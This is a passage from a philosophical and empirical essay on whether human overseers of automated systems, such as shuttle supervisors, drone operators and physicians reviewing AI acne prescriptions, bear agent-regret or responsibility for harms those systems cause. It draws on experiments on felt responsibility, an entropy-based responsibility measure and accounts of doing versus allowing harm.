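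Later research casts doubt on the timing measure in particular. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points to experiments in which binding was about as strong for unintended actions as for intended ones. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites evidence that binding depends on causation rather than intention. If so, Berberian's participants may have seen a weaker causal link between the command and its result. Binding would then be a poor measure of control, but it could still be relevant to agent-regret, since the lorry driver regrets something he caused without intending to.

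The ratings of control are easier to interpret, but automation doesn't always lower them. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had 60 adults follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly corrected part of their error. When the computer corrected a third of the error, people felt more in control than they did without help. Their sense of control began to decline only when the computer corrected more than 90% of the error.

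These participants did not know about the help, so they may have taken credit for the computer's skill. But Ueda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people felt more in control even though they had been told about such help. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. In its two experiments, people's sense of agency depended only on whether what they saw matched their goal, even if their own movement was not a good way to reach it.

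The joystick participants also kept moving throughout, whereas Berberian's participants handed whole steps over to the autopilot. A driver with steering assistance is probably more like the joystick participants, and the shuttle supervisor is more like someone watching the autopilot.

If people feel in control when they reach their goals, an operator may feel in control during hundreds of safe journeys and hardly at all during an accident. Sullivan can't have felt much control when he pulled the stick and nothing happened. But agent-regret usually comes later, when people think about what they did, so a weak sense of agency during an accident doesn't guarantee weak regret afterwards. The supervisor may have felt helpless as she pressed the stop button and still believe that she killed the man.

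### One option or two

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked people directly whether they felt responsible for a crash. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that normally flew itself. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

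A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions, four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible.

Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with one option agreed significantly less than everyone else. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and felt less able to understand or foresee it. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six options, so a single alternative was apparently enough to sustain it.

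*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an earlier experiment that found a more gradual pattern. People's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number and weakest with one. Agency and responsibility may behave differently here. Someone with two buttons may feel less free than someone with six, but after a crash either can think "I should have pressed a different one".

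In the tenth video, though, pressing the other button would not have saved the drone in any of the four groups. The groups differed only in how easily they could believe otherwise. Some of the responsibility the drone overseers felt probably came from a mistake about what would have happened, whereas Williams's driver is right that acting differently would have saved the child. The overseers may also have understood "responsible" in different ways.

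When people had no choice and felt less responsible, they do not seem to have shifted much of the responsibility to the AI or its developer. According to the paper's abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between conditions, but the results section reports a significant difference for the AI between people with one option and people with six. That difference seems to be small. Dividing the test statistic by one less than the number of participants, a common measure of effect size for this kind of test, gives about 0.36 for people's own responsibility (98.87 divided by 273) and 0.04 for the AI's (11.35 divided by 273). The developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

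Participants with one option made better decisions than the others, because the AI had in effect decided for them. Limiting people to two or four options did not make their decisions significantly better than leaving all six. The single-option limit was the only restriction that clearly improved safety, but it was also the one that made overseers feel less responsible, which is awkward for anyone designing such a system.

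Faas and colleagues warn designers against responding with pseudo-choices, such as a second button that achieves nothing. Their participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, presumably because it would not have helped the drone. A useless second option might keep an overseer feeling responsible without giving her more control, which would make her a likely moral crumple zone.

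### Calculating the operator's share

Judging whether operators feel more responsible than their contribution warrants requires a measure of that contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They measure only causal responsibility, which they treat as the part of the final outcome that nobody could predict from the machine alone.

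The model uses entropy, which is information theory's measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. Suppose an alarm advises an operator, who then makes the final decision. Let Y be what the alarm indicates, X what the operator chooses and Z the resulting action. Douer and Meyer define the operator's responsibility as:

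Resp(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X)

H(X/Y) is the uncertainty left about the operator's choice once we know what the alarm indicated. Her score is 0 if she always obeys the alarm, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her choices are unrelated to it.

Take an inspector in a factory whose alarm flags half of all items as defective. She follows it nine times in ten, whether it flags an item or not. She therefore rejects half of the items overall (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5), so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the alarm has given its verdict, there is a 90% chance that she will agree and a 10% chance that she won't:

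H(X/Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

Her score is 0.469 divided by 1, or about 0.47. This is much higher than the 10% rate at which she overrules the alarm, because entropy gives a lot of weight to occasional departures. If she overruled it one time in a hundred, her score would be about 0.08.

The formula gives odd results in some cases. An inspector who always did the opposite of what the alarm indicated would score 0, because her choices would still be perfectly predictable from the alarm, while one who ignored it and tossed a coin would score 1. Douer and Meyer avoid such cases in their predictions by assuming that the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is. The score then depends mostly on whether the operator or the machine is better at the task. In their model of an autonomous weapon, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine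 is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, even though the operator always makes the final decision.

Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in charge of a decision does not ensure that the person affects it much. They also warn that falsely telling operators they are responsible may burden them with self-blame. The model seems useful for supporting these points but is less suited to explaining a particular accident, because its score is an average over many decisions and it ignores how much time the operator has. If the shuttle supervisor always sends the shuttle out when the software reports a clear route, her score is 0, but she is still a cause of the death in Porter and colleagues' sense.

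### What people feel compared with what they contribute

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors, telling defective items from intact ones by the height of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed them how a machine had classified each item. Half of the students had a harder task because their two kinds of rectangle were more alike. Every student worked with two machines, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%.

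The table compares the model's recommended share for a perfectly rational inspector, the share the students took, and their own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | Machine | Recommended share | Actual share | Student's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

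The students' ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with their actual shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. The students with the hard task and the better machine took on far more of the decision than they should have, because they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

However, in a further analysis, the actual share explained only about a third of the link between the experimental conditions and the students' ratings. Their beliefs about how good the machine was mattered more. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company that exaggerates what its automation can do may make operators feel less responsible without changing what they contribute.

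These ratings also measure something narrower than most people mean by responsibility. They average the students' responses to three statements about how much they had relied on the machine. Only a separate question used the word "responsible", asking whether a human aided by this machine remains responsible for the classification process. Students gave average ratings of 4.3 to 5.0 on that question for the better machine, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer rescale the two sets of ratings before comparing them, and then find similar patterns. But the original ratings may differ because the students thought that a person who contributes little to a decision can remain responsible for it, like someone who signs a document that a colleague drafted.

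Other people may judge an operator's share of responsibility differently from the operator. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did the hard version of the task while 30 others sat behind them and watched. The students doing the task rated their contribution at 4.5 with the less accurate machine and 2.5 with the better one. The observers' ratings were closer together, at 4.2 and 3.1, so they seem to have taken too little account of how good the machine was. The students doing the task also erred, rating the less accurate machine as worse than themselves when it was equally good.

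Douer and Meyer report a similar result from a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes the study as a first application, limited to simple automation and one type of failure.

Two studies suggest that the public sometimes takes automation into account when assigning blame, but may overlook how little a particular operator could do. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. Their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. *In the loop, out of sync* describes an AI triage system that misclassifies a patient, who dies. People held a nurse about equally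 responsible whether she had to authorise each decision or only intervene when necessary. A nurse who could only approve the AI's choice might therefore feel less responsible than the public thinks she is.

### A simulated crash and a real death

The participants in Faas and colleagues' study knew that nobody was hurt when the drone crashed. They were new to the job, did not have to face a victim's family or an investigation, and were not risking their careers. They also answered the questions within minutes of the crash, and their ratings might have changed later, as those of the psychiatrists in Malaysia did.

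A real death might make people feel more responsible, because there is more to regret. But it might also give them a stronger reason to blame the machine, especially if they expect to be prosecuted. We can't tell from the laboratory studies which effect is greater.

The finding about single options seems particularly hard to apply to real accidents. Participants who could select only one action had nothing else to reproach themselves with, because the experiment involved only their choice on the screen. A real operator can also regret earlier decisions. Even if the shuttle supervisor's console had only one button, she could still wish that she had held the shuttle at the depot, reported the missed detections more forcefully or swapped shifts. Some of these thoughts would be unreasonable, but they would still give her an alternative to compare with what she did.

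The experiments are more informative about how people respond to the design of a task. They randomly assign conditions, which no accident investigator can do, and participants felt much less responsible when they had only one option. This is good reason to expect that a console's design affects what overseers feel on an ordinary working day, but it doesn't show how they would feel after killing someone.

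### Whether feeling responsible makes people careful

People often argue that overseers should feel responsible because they will then pay more attention. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task tend to feel less responsible for it. The same seems to happen when they share a task with an automatic system, and they may then accept its recommendations without checking them properly. Caplinger, the Uber operator who didn't remember typing on his phone in a moving car, may be an example, though boredom would explain his behaviour equally well.

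The drone study does not directly support this argument. The group that felt least responsible made the best decisions, because the AI had removed the bad options, and the other groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt or how well they decided. The study wasn't designed to test whether people who feel more responsible watch more closely. Such a test would have to vary how responsible participants feel while giving everyone the same options, for instance by telling some of them that they would have to explain any crash.

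Feeling responsible can also make people too cautious. Research that Liu and Liu (2025) cite in *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* indicates that people who expect to regret a decision tend to avoid risk. In medicine, Thiessen and colleagues argue that anticipating agent-regret in particular can undermine clinical decisions. Suppose an operation gives a patient a better chance than leaving the disease untreated, but might kill her during surgery. A surgeon who dreads thinking "I killed her" has a reason to advise against it that the patient does not share, because a death from the disease would not feel like the surgeon's doing.

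A supervisor could make the same mistake by stopping the shuttle at every shadow. Passengers would fall when it braked, and cars behind might run into it, but the supervisor would be less likely to send it into a pedestrian. Douer and Meyer's study shows that too much intervention can do harm, since the students with the better machine would have done well to leave it alone. But those students overrated their own ability and did not feel especially responsible, so they probably did not interfere out of regret.

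What colleagues do may affect whether anticipated regret leads an overseer to intervene or defer. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee on a first assignment at a consulting firm. They could get help with a market analysis from a senior analyst or an AI tool, and had seen which one their manager or colleagues usually chose. Participants then read which one they had picked and that the client was disappointed with the report.

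People reported more regret when they had gone against the usual practice, and more when they had used AI than when they had asked the analyst. The extra regret about AI was smaller where using AI was normal. Whether the example came from a manager or from colleagues made no significant difference. Kornowicz and colleagues found that participants blamed technology less than they blamed people, and think this increased the regret of those who had chosen AI. Without a senior analyst to be angry with, someone who has followed a chatbot's bad advice may feel that they have only themselves to blame.

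In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people who received guidance while working with data rated how much they regretted relying on it. The median rating was 5.0 when the guidance came from AI, 2.0 when it came from an expert or a group of analysts, and 3.5 when it had no stated source.

The stakes in this research are low. Stachowicz and Idzikowska (2026), in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, compare following advice with rejecting it, a choice close to an overseer's. But their 212 participants only imagined buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares, and people can regret a purchase as a bad choice even if it leaves nobody else worse off.

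With that caution, the result about usual practice suggests that operators could come to regret overruling a machine more than relying on it. In a hospital where few doctors use AI to read scans, a doctor who relies on it and misses a tumour may feel worse than one who missed it unaided. Once everyone relies on the AI, overruling it becomes unusual, and a doctor who wrongly does so may feel more regret than one who wrongly accepts its reading. A doctor who expects this has a reason to accept readings she doubts, and if she does, the hospital would lose the independent check it employs her to provide.

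Deferring to an AI may not spare a doctor regret. *Kicking Yourself* (2025) reports that people comparing their options expect to feel less culpable for a bad outcome if they follow someone else's opinion. But according to Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame*, people felt more culpable after following bad advice than after making a poor decision on their own, and blamed themselves more than the adviser. They kept thinking about how they could have ignored the advice. If the same is true of advice from AI, a doctor who accepts its reading against her own judgement may feel worse about a missed tumour than if the mistake had been entirely hers.

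## Is a harm the overseer failed to stop the overseer's own doing?

The lorry driver hit the child with a vehicle he was steering. An overseer's connection to a harm is usually weaker, because a machine did something and she didn't stop it. If she thinks "I killed him", she may be wrong, and regret based on that thought would then be mistaken in much the same way as misplaced guilt.

The shuttle supervisor sent the shuttle out herself. But suppose a colleague sends it out at 6 a.m. and she takes over the screen at 7. Ten minutes later the man steps into the road, and she presses the stop button too late to save him. She didn't set the shuttle going, so if the death is her doing at all, it must be because she failed to prevent it.

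Much of the relevant philosophy concerns the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Samuel Scheffler's argument that people who treat one another as responsible agents must draw some such distinction, though philosophers disagree about where it lies. Several accounts could help with the overseer's case, but only one is about agent-regret.

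### A decisive cause

Geoffrey Scarre, in *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, holds that regret is agent-regret only if the person played a "determinative or decisive causal role" in the bad outcome. He contrasts this with regret at not winning the lottery, where the player bought a ticket but had no control over the draw. He suggests the label "patient regret" for regret about misfortunes that merely happen to someone.

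The lottery is not an ideal example, because a lack of control can't be what disqualifies the player from agent-regret. The child's dash into the road was outside the lorry driver's control too, and Scarre accepts that the driver can feel agent-regret. A better explanation is that buying the ticket did not cause the disappointment, since the player would have won nothing without it either, whereas the child would have lived if the driver had stayed at home.

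"Decisive" could mean that the harm would not have happened without the cause, a standard broad enough to include whoever parked the van. It could also mean the most important cause. That might exclude the supervisor even if she had sent the shuttle out herself, because the missed detection explains the death better than her routine press of a button.

On both readings, the supervisor who took over at seven has no agent-regret in Scarre's sense, whatever she feels, because nothing she did or failed to do at ten past seven made any difference. If a quicker press would have saved the man, the readings give different answers, because her delay made a difference but few people would call it the main cause of his death.

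### Part of the sequence

Suppose a man sits in a parked car at the top of a slope that ends in a cliff. Someone who pushes the car over the edge kills him, while someone who sees it rolling and doesn't put a rock under the wheel lets him die. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard, 2008) develops an idea of Philippa Foot's to explain the difference. On this account, an agent brings about an outcome if and only if the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it.

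Woollard's later work, which Enck and Condley use in their article on clinicians, adds the rule that only "substantial" facts can be part of a sequence. Positive facts, such as that someone pushed the car, are always substantial, but negative facts, such as that nobody put a rock under the wheel, are substantial only if they contradict what people normally presuppose. Other negative facts are mere conditions of the harm, and a person whose behaviour was such a condition has allowed the harm but not done it.

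The rule about negative facts matters for overseers because not pressing a button is a negative fact. Arguably, not pressing it is also contrary to what people presuppose, since passengers and pedestrians assume somebody is watching the shuttle and will stop it if necessary. If so, the rule implies that an overseer who could have stopped the shuttle and didn't has done the harm, much as if she had been driving.

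This seems too broad. Swimmers presuppose that a lifeguard is watching, but if he is looking the other way when one of them gets into trouble, he lets her drown rather than drowning her, though he may be badly at fault. It seems better to limit the presuppositions to how things ordinarily work and leave out what people's jobs require of them. Even then, the line will be hard to draw for a machine that works safely only with a person watching it, because the watching is both the person's job and part of how the machine ordinarily works.

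Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland would add a third category, enabling harm. As Woollard describes their view, a clear case of doing harm has two features: the person is relevant to the harm through something they did, and a complete causal process links that action to the harm. Unlocking a gate and letting out a dangerous dog seems to have only the first feature, because the action just removes an obstacle. Some approvals may be like this, as when an office worker approves a payment that an AI agent was already set to make.

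### What a person can rely on doing

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a way to distinguish failing to do something from merely not doing it. According to his theory, as Greenberg states it in *What Does It Say About Me*, a person is responsible for doing something if and only if it results from the functioning or malfunctioning of their powers of rational agency within their "domain of secure competence". This domain covers what a person can confidently expect to do if they try, unless something defeats them.

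Most adults can rely on themselves to carry a cup of tea across a room. If one of them drops it on a guest's foot, the failure is theirs, even if they were trying to be careful. Few people can rely on themselves to catch a cup that somebody else has dropped, so someone who misses it hasn't failed in the same sense.

Raz was mainly interested in negligence, and his theory fits the lorry driver poorly. The child died because she ran into the road, not because the driver's competence malfunctioned, so her death does not seem to be his responsibility in Raz's sense, even though he plainly killed her. The theory therefore can't be a general test of agent-regret, but it helps with omissions. An experienced radiologist who misses an obvious tumour that the AI also missed has failed at something she can normally do, while a passer-by who didn't stop the shuttle hasn't failed at anything.

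Overseers are often somewhere in between. A person who can rely on herself to brake for a pedestrian while driving may not be able to after hours of watching a car drive itself. Automation can therefore shrink an operator's domain of competence while her skills stay the same. Her employer may not notice, since she has the same licence and sits in the same seat.

Raz's theory must also specify what falls within a person's domain. If confidence alone determined this, an overseer who overrated herself, as Douer and Meyer's students did, would be responsible for more than an equally skilled but modest one. Measured performance would be a fairer standard. An employer could plant errors in the system's output during an ordinary shift and count how many the overseers catch.

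### Ties to the system

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a kind of responsibility that a person can have without causing a harm or failing to stop it. In one example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. People expect the child's parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If the parents only scolded the child, as a diner at the next table might, they would seem to have missed something about being parents.

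Goetze uses the term "moral entanglement" for the parents' relation to what their child did. It arises when it is unclear how far a person's own agency is involved in the behaviour of someone or something else. When that behaviour causes harm, the entangled person has reason to do much of what they would owe if they were personally responsible for it. The reason is stronger if the tie is more central to who they are. Parents may therefore have an obligation to apologise for their child, while citizens may have only some reason to apologise for their state.

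Goetze writes about computing professionals, who are often too far from a particular harm for anyone to blame them for it. They chose the training data, set the goals and judged when the training was finished, so their intentions shape how the system behaves. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct the system's errors. Most operators did none of this and know much less about how the system works.

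Part of Goetze's argument still applies to overseers. Goetze holds that people who use a system can be entangled with the harm it does, because how they deploy it determines the inputs it receives. If an autonomous drone kills a child, the military personnel who authorised its use are entangled with the killing, as are the engineers who designed it. A supervisor who checks the route and sends the shuttle out is in a similar position. The supervisor who takes over at seven is less entangled, because she chose neither the route nor the time.

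The supervisor is like a professional dog walker. If a dog bites a passer-by, people expect the walker to apologise, look at the wound and hand over the owner's phone number, but not to explain how the dog was brought up. Likewise, the supervisor can tell the family what she saw and when she pressed the button, but somebody else has to explain why the software missed a man in the road.

Goetze's appeal to identity transfers less well. Suppose two supervisors share a control room and have done the same things, but one has wanted to work in transport since childhood and the other is doing the job to pay for a college course. Goetze's account seems to imply that the devoted supervisor has the stronger reason to apologise. It may well predict which of them will feel worse, but the victim's family would hardly accept that the student owes them less because the job means less to her.

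Moral entanglement is also a poor guide to what someone has done. Goetze draws on David Enoch's work on taking responsibility, which, like Kiener's work on strict moral answerability, is about what a person owes or should take on. The parents at the dinner can apologise wholeheartedly without thinking "I burned him", which would be false. An overseer can be entangled with a death in the same way and have nothing of her own to regret.

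### The acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the approval came with three stages of physician review. The pilot is a convenient test because the physician's part changes across these stages while the machine's task stays the same.

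Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, with about 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third stage, physicians check only a weekly sample.

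Suppose a man with mild acne has a faint patch of eczema beside his nose, which barely shows in his photographs. The AI chooses a cream that suits most people, but the cream burns the patch and leaves a scar. The physician overseeing the pilot is careful throughout.

#### Approval in advance

In the first stage, the man gets the cream only because the physician approved it, so her approval is an action that contributed to his burn. She can truthfully think "I approved the cream that scarred him", which is close to what Nurse M can think about the mislabelled drug.

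The AI's choice of cream is only a recommendation until the physician approves it and makes it a prescription. Barry and Øverland might say that she enabled the harm, since the AI chose the cream, but she contributes more than someone who unlocks a gate. A physician who approved everything without looking would be a better example of an enabler, but she would also be at fault.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A physician who nearly always agrees has little influence over the prescriptions as a whole, at least by Douer and Meyer's measure, but she is still one of the causes of each prescription she approves.

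Raz's theory separates two things she might regret, approving the cream and missing the eczema. Approving acne treatments is well within her competence, so the approval is hers. Whether missing the eczema was her failure depends on whether she can normally see such a patch in a photograph. If hardly any dermatologist could, she still approved the wrong cream, but missing the eczema wasn't her failure.

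#### Review afterwards

In the second stage, the answer depends on whether the harm came before the review. If the man has already burned his face when the physician opens his file, her review can't have contributed to the burn. She can help him, but she has nothing to regret about how it happened.

If he hasn't collected the cream yet, she can still withdraw the prescription. She looks at the photographs, sees nothing wrong and moves on to the next patient. Withdrawing it would have spared him, so she may count as a decisive cause on the generous reading of Scarre. On Woollard's account she probably allowed the harm, because everything from the AI's choice to the burn would have happened the same way if she had been on holiday.

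The physician would therefore be exaggerating if she said "I scarred him", but she could truthfully say "I could have stopped it." Williams allowed the passenger in the lorry a similar thought. Having been able to stop it gives her something to regret that a stranger lacks, and if she can normally see such patches, she can add that she missed this one.

#### A weekly sample

In the third stage, the physician may never open the man's file. If she doesn't, she plays no decisive part in his case and exercises no competence in it, well or badly. The only relevant fact about her behaviour is that she didn't open a file nobody expected her to open. Only Goetze's account connects her to him, through her role in the programme.

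That connection varies from one physician to another. Zaid Fadul is Nolla's chief medical adviser and one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. Someone who helps run a programme and decides what it should treat has a connection to every patient in it, much as Goetze's designers do. A doctor who only reads a batch of files every Friday has a much weaker one.

Her earlier work may connect her to him in another way. Fadul told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the first 100 patients were critically important, in addition to the more than 10,000 cases the company tested beforehand. If good results from those patients reassure the company and the state that the AI can prescribe alone, the physician who approved their prescriptions has contributed a little to every later one. But her contribution is distant, like that of a driving examiner who passes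 a learner, who then hits someone years later. The examiner might well think about the accident, but would be wrong to see it as something they did themselves.

#### A name on the prescription

Paperwork can make an overseer seem more closely connected to a harm than she was. Another company, Doctronic, runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Drug Topics (2026), one of the company's physicians will remain listed as the prescriber even when the AI decides independently. A doctor could therefore find her name on a harmful prescription that she never saw.

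Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems it causes. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, who says courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI will have the same responsibility. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the pilot and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

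These arrangements help determine who pays, but they don't change what the doctor did. She may reasonably regret lending her name to a system she could not check. She would be mistaken, though, to conclude from her name on the label that she chose the cream.

### A takeover demanded too late

Sometimes an overseer is present and attentive but has no time to act. Suppose a software fault makes a self-driving bus swerve towards a cyclist. The takeover alarm sounds 0.2 seconds before impact, about as much warning as Uber's car gave in Tempe. By the time the safety operator grabs the wheel, the bus has already hit her.

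Scarre, Woollard and Raz would probably all deny that the driver's failure to prevent the collision makes it his doing. He couldn't have steered away, so his not doing so made no difference. Nobody could sensibly have presupposed that he would, and no driver can rely on reacting that fast. Goetze similarly observes that people who could switch a system off will often notice the danger too late.

The operator may have done something earlier, though. If he switched on the self-driving mode at the depot, he started the sequence that killed the cyclist, and he can regret that for the same reason the supervisor can regret sending out the shuttle. If a colleague switched it on, his position is closer to that of the passenger in the lorry. He may feel like the driver because his hands were on the wheel, but he wasn't driving.

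### When a bystander's regret is more accurate

The table compares the prescriptions with the bus, on the assumption that somebody else switched on the bus's self-driving mode.

| Case | Decisive cause? | Part of the sequence? | Failure within secure competence? | Morally entangled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves the cream in advance | Yes | Yes, or she enabled the harm | Only if she can normally see such a patch | Yes |
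| Physician passes it afterwards, in time to withdraw it | Perhaps | Probably not | Only if she can normally see such a patch | Yes |
| Physician never opens the file | No | No | No | Weakly, unless she helps to run the programme |
| Bus operator gets the alarm too late | No | No | No | Weakly |

The accounts mostly agree about the physician who approves the cream in advance, and only Goetze's implies any tie in the last two cases. They disagree most about the physician who reviews the prescription in time to withdraw it. Her position is also the most typical of oversight, because she has a real chance to stop the harm but did not start it.

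For the physician who never opened the file and the operator who had no time, a bystander's regret is more accurate than agent-regret, though that doesn't mean they should care less. Scarre observes that it sounds odd to say one regrets the Black Death, because regret needs some involvement, but he thinks seeing an accident up close is enough. The bus operator, who saw a woman die in front of him, can regret her death for the rest of his life without believing that he killed her.

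An overseer can be a bystander to a harm even though her job is to prevent it. Her job does distinguish her from a stranger, because she has questions to answer and may feel the death as a defeat. But firefighters who arrive after the roof has fallen in were also there to save the people inside. They may understandably grieve more than the neighbours do, but one who thought "I killed them" would be wrong.

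If it's unclear from the log whether the supervisor who took over at seven could have saved the man by reacting faster, her colleagues can't honestly tell her that nothing she could have done would have helped, but they can tell her that she didn't send the shuttle out.

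## Can an overseer take responsibility without being to blame?

The supervisor who took over at seven could write to the dead man's family, tell them that she was at the screen, and offer to answer their questions. Most people would say that she was taking responsibility without confessing to anything.

Taking responsibility is an act, usually done by saying so. Feeling responsible is a state of mind, and it can be mistaken, as when some of the drone overseers felt responsible for a crash that no button could have prevented. Being responsible depends on the person's actual connection to the harm, and Porter and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires both control and foresight. A chief executive can take responsibility for an accident by reading out a lawyer's statement while feeling nothing, and an engineer who feels dreadful about the same accident may stay silent.

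A driver who was texting takes responsibility by admitting that he was at fault. An overseer who did nothing wrong has no fault to admit, so if she takes responsibility, she must be either acknowledging some other kind of responsibility or acquiring one she didn't have before.

### Accepting more than one's share

Susan Wolf, in "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001), describes a virtue that she says has no name. People who have it accept that the consequences of their acts are theirs to deal with, including the accidental ones, and they don't narrow their account of what they did to avoid that burden. Suppose a dog bumps a guest's elbow and he spills red wine on the carpet. He could truthfully blame the dog, but a guest with this virtue would fetch a cloth and offer to pay for the cleaning.

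Wolf compares the virtue to generosity, because it means giving something up to help others. She also thinks it expresses a kind of self-knowledge. People constantly affect one another by accident as well as on purpose, and someone who accepts responsibility only for the results she intended has a false picture of her place in the world.

The comparison to generosity explains why people would admire the supervisor for writing to the family. But because nobody can demand generosity as a right, it also implies that if she never writes, she was only less kind than she might have been. Wolf herself calls it appalling to dismiss a death one has caused as bad luck, and most people would use a much milder word for someone who doesn't give to charity.

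David Enoch argues that Williams's lorry driver is not responsible for the death immediately after the accident, but can become responsible by taking responsibility, and ought to do so. Promises can work in the same way, which suggests that the view is not circular, though it may sound so. A father may be obliged to promise his frightened daughter that he will be there when she wakes from an operation, but he has no promise to keep until he makes one.

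On Enoch's view, people can take responsibility only for harms within what he calls the penumbra of their agency, meaning harms closely connected to what they plainly did. The movements of the planets, for example, fall outside it. Much of an overseer's work seems to fall within it, including pressing the stop button too late and passing a prescription without noticing the patient's eczema. The penumbra largely overlaps with what Goetze calls moral entanglement.

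Enoch's view is awkward in one respect, because if the driver ought to take responsibility, the accident must already have put him under some obligation. It would be simpler to say that he is already responsible in some way and ought to acknowledge it.

### The Lorry Driver Paradox

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, takes this simpler route. He starts from a puzzle that he had presented a year earlier in the article *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). His Lorry Driver Paradox consists of three claims that each seem true but can't all be true together. Reconstructed from his discussion of the case, they are roughly these:

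1. The driver owes the child's family an answer for her death.
2. People owe an answer only for harms they are morally responsible for.
3. The driver is not morally responsible for the death, because he was not at fault.

Someone who rejects the first claim has to accept that the driver may tell the family that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Rejecting the second means explaining why he owes them more than a sympathetic neighbour does. Kiener rejects the third. He thinks a person can be morally responsible without fault, though not to blame.

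Kiener calls this kind of responsibility strict moral answerability. *AI and Responsibility* gives a sufficient condition for it: a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions, so the lorry driver meets the condition however carefully he drove. The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence. Under strict liability, a defendant can be convicted despite taking every care, whereas the driver can avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

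The driver's answer may be short, and Kiener suggests "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control". The driver should also acknowledge his part in the death and assure the family that he respects other people's safety. An eyewitness might describe the collision better but could do neither of these things. Even if the family already knows he was careful, he still owes them an answer, because they may need to hear it from him.

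Kiener bases his argument on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If a parent has good reason to take the children to the beach but doesn't go today, he has a reason to go tomorrow. If he can't go tomorrow either, he should make it up to them or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, but walking away would disrespect her and her family, adding a second harm to the first. Answering them is at least part of the next best thing.

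The comparison is inexact because the parent didn't do what he had reason to do, while the driver took every precaution he should have. Kiener replies that the driver still failed to achieve what the precautions were for. Kiener's point about disrespect seems stronger, but Enoch could accept it too, since it shows that the driver should answer the family, but not whether he was answerable before he spoke. The two views differ most clearly if the driver refuses to answer them. For Enoch, he has failed to take on an obligation he ought to have taken on, while for Kiener he is withholding something he already owes the family.

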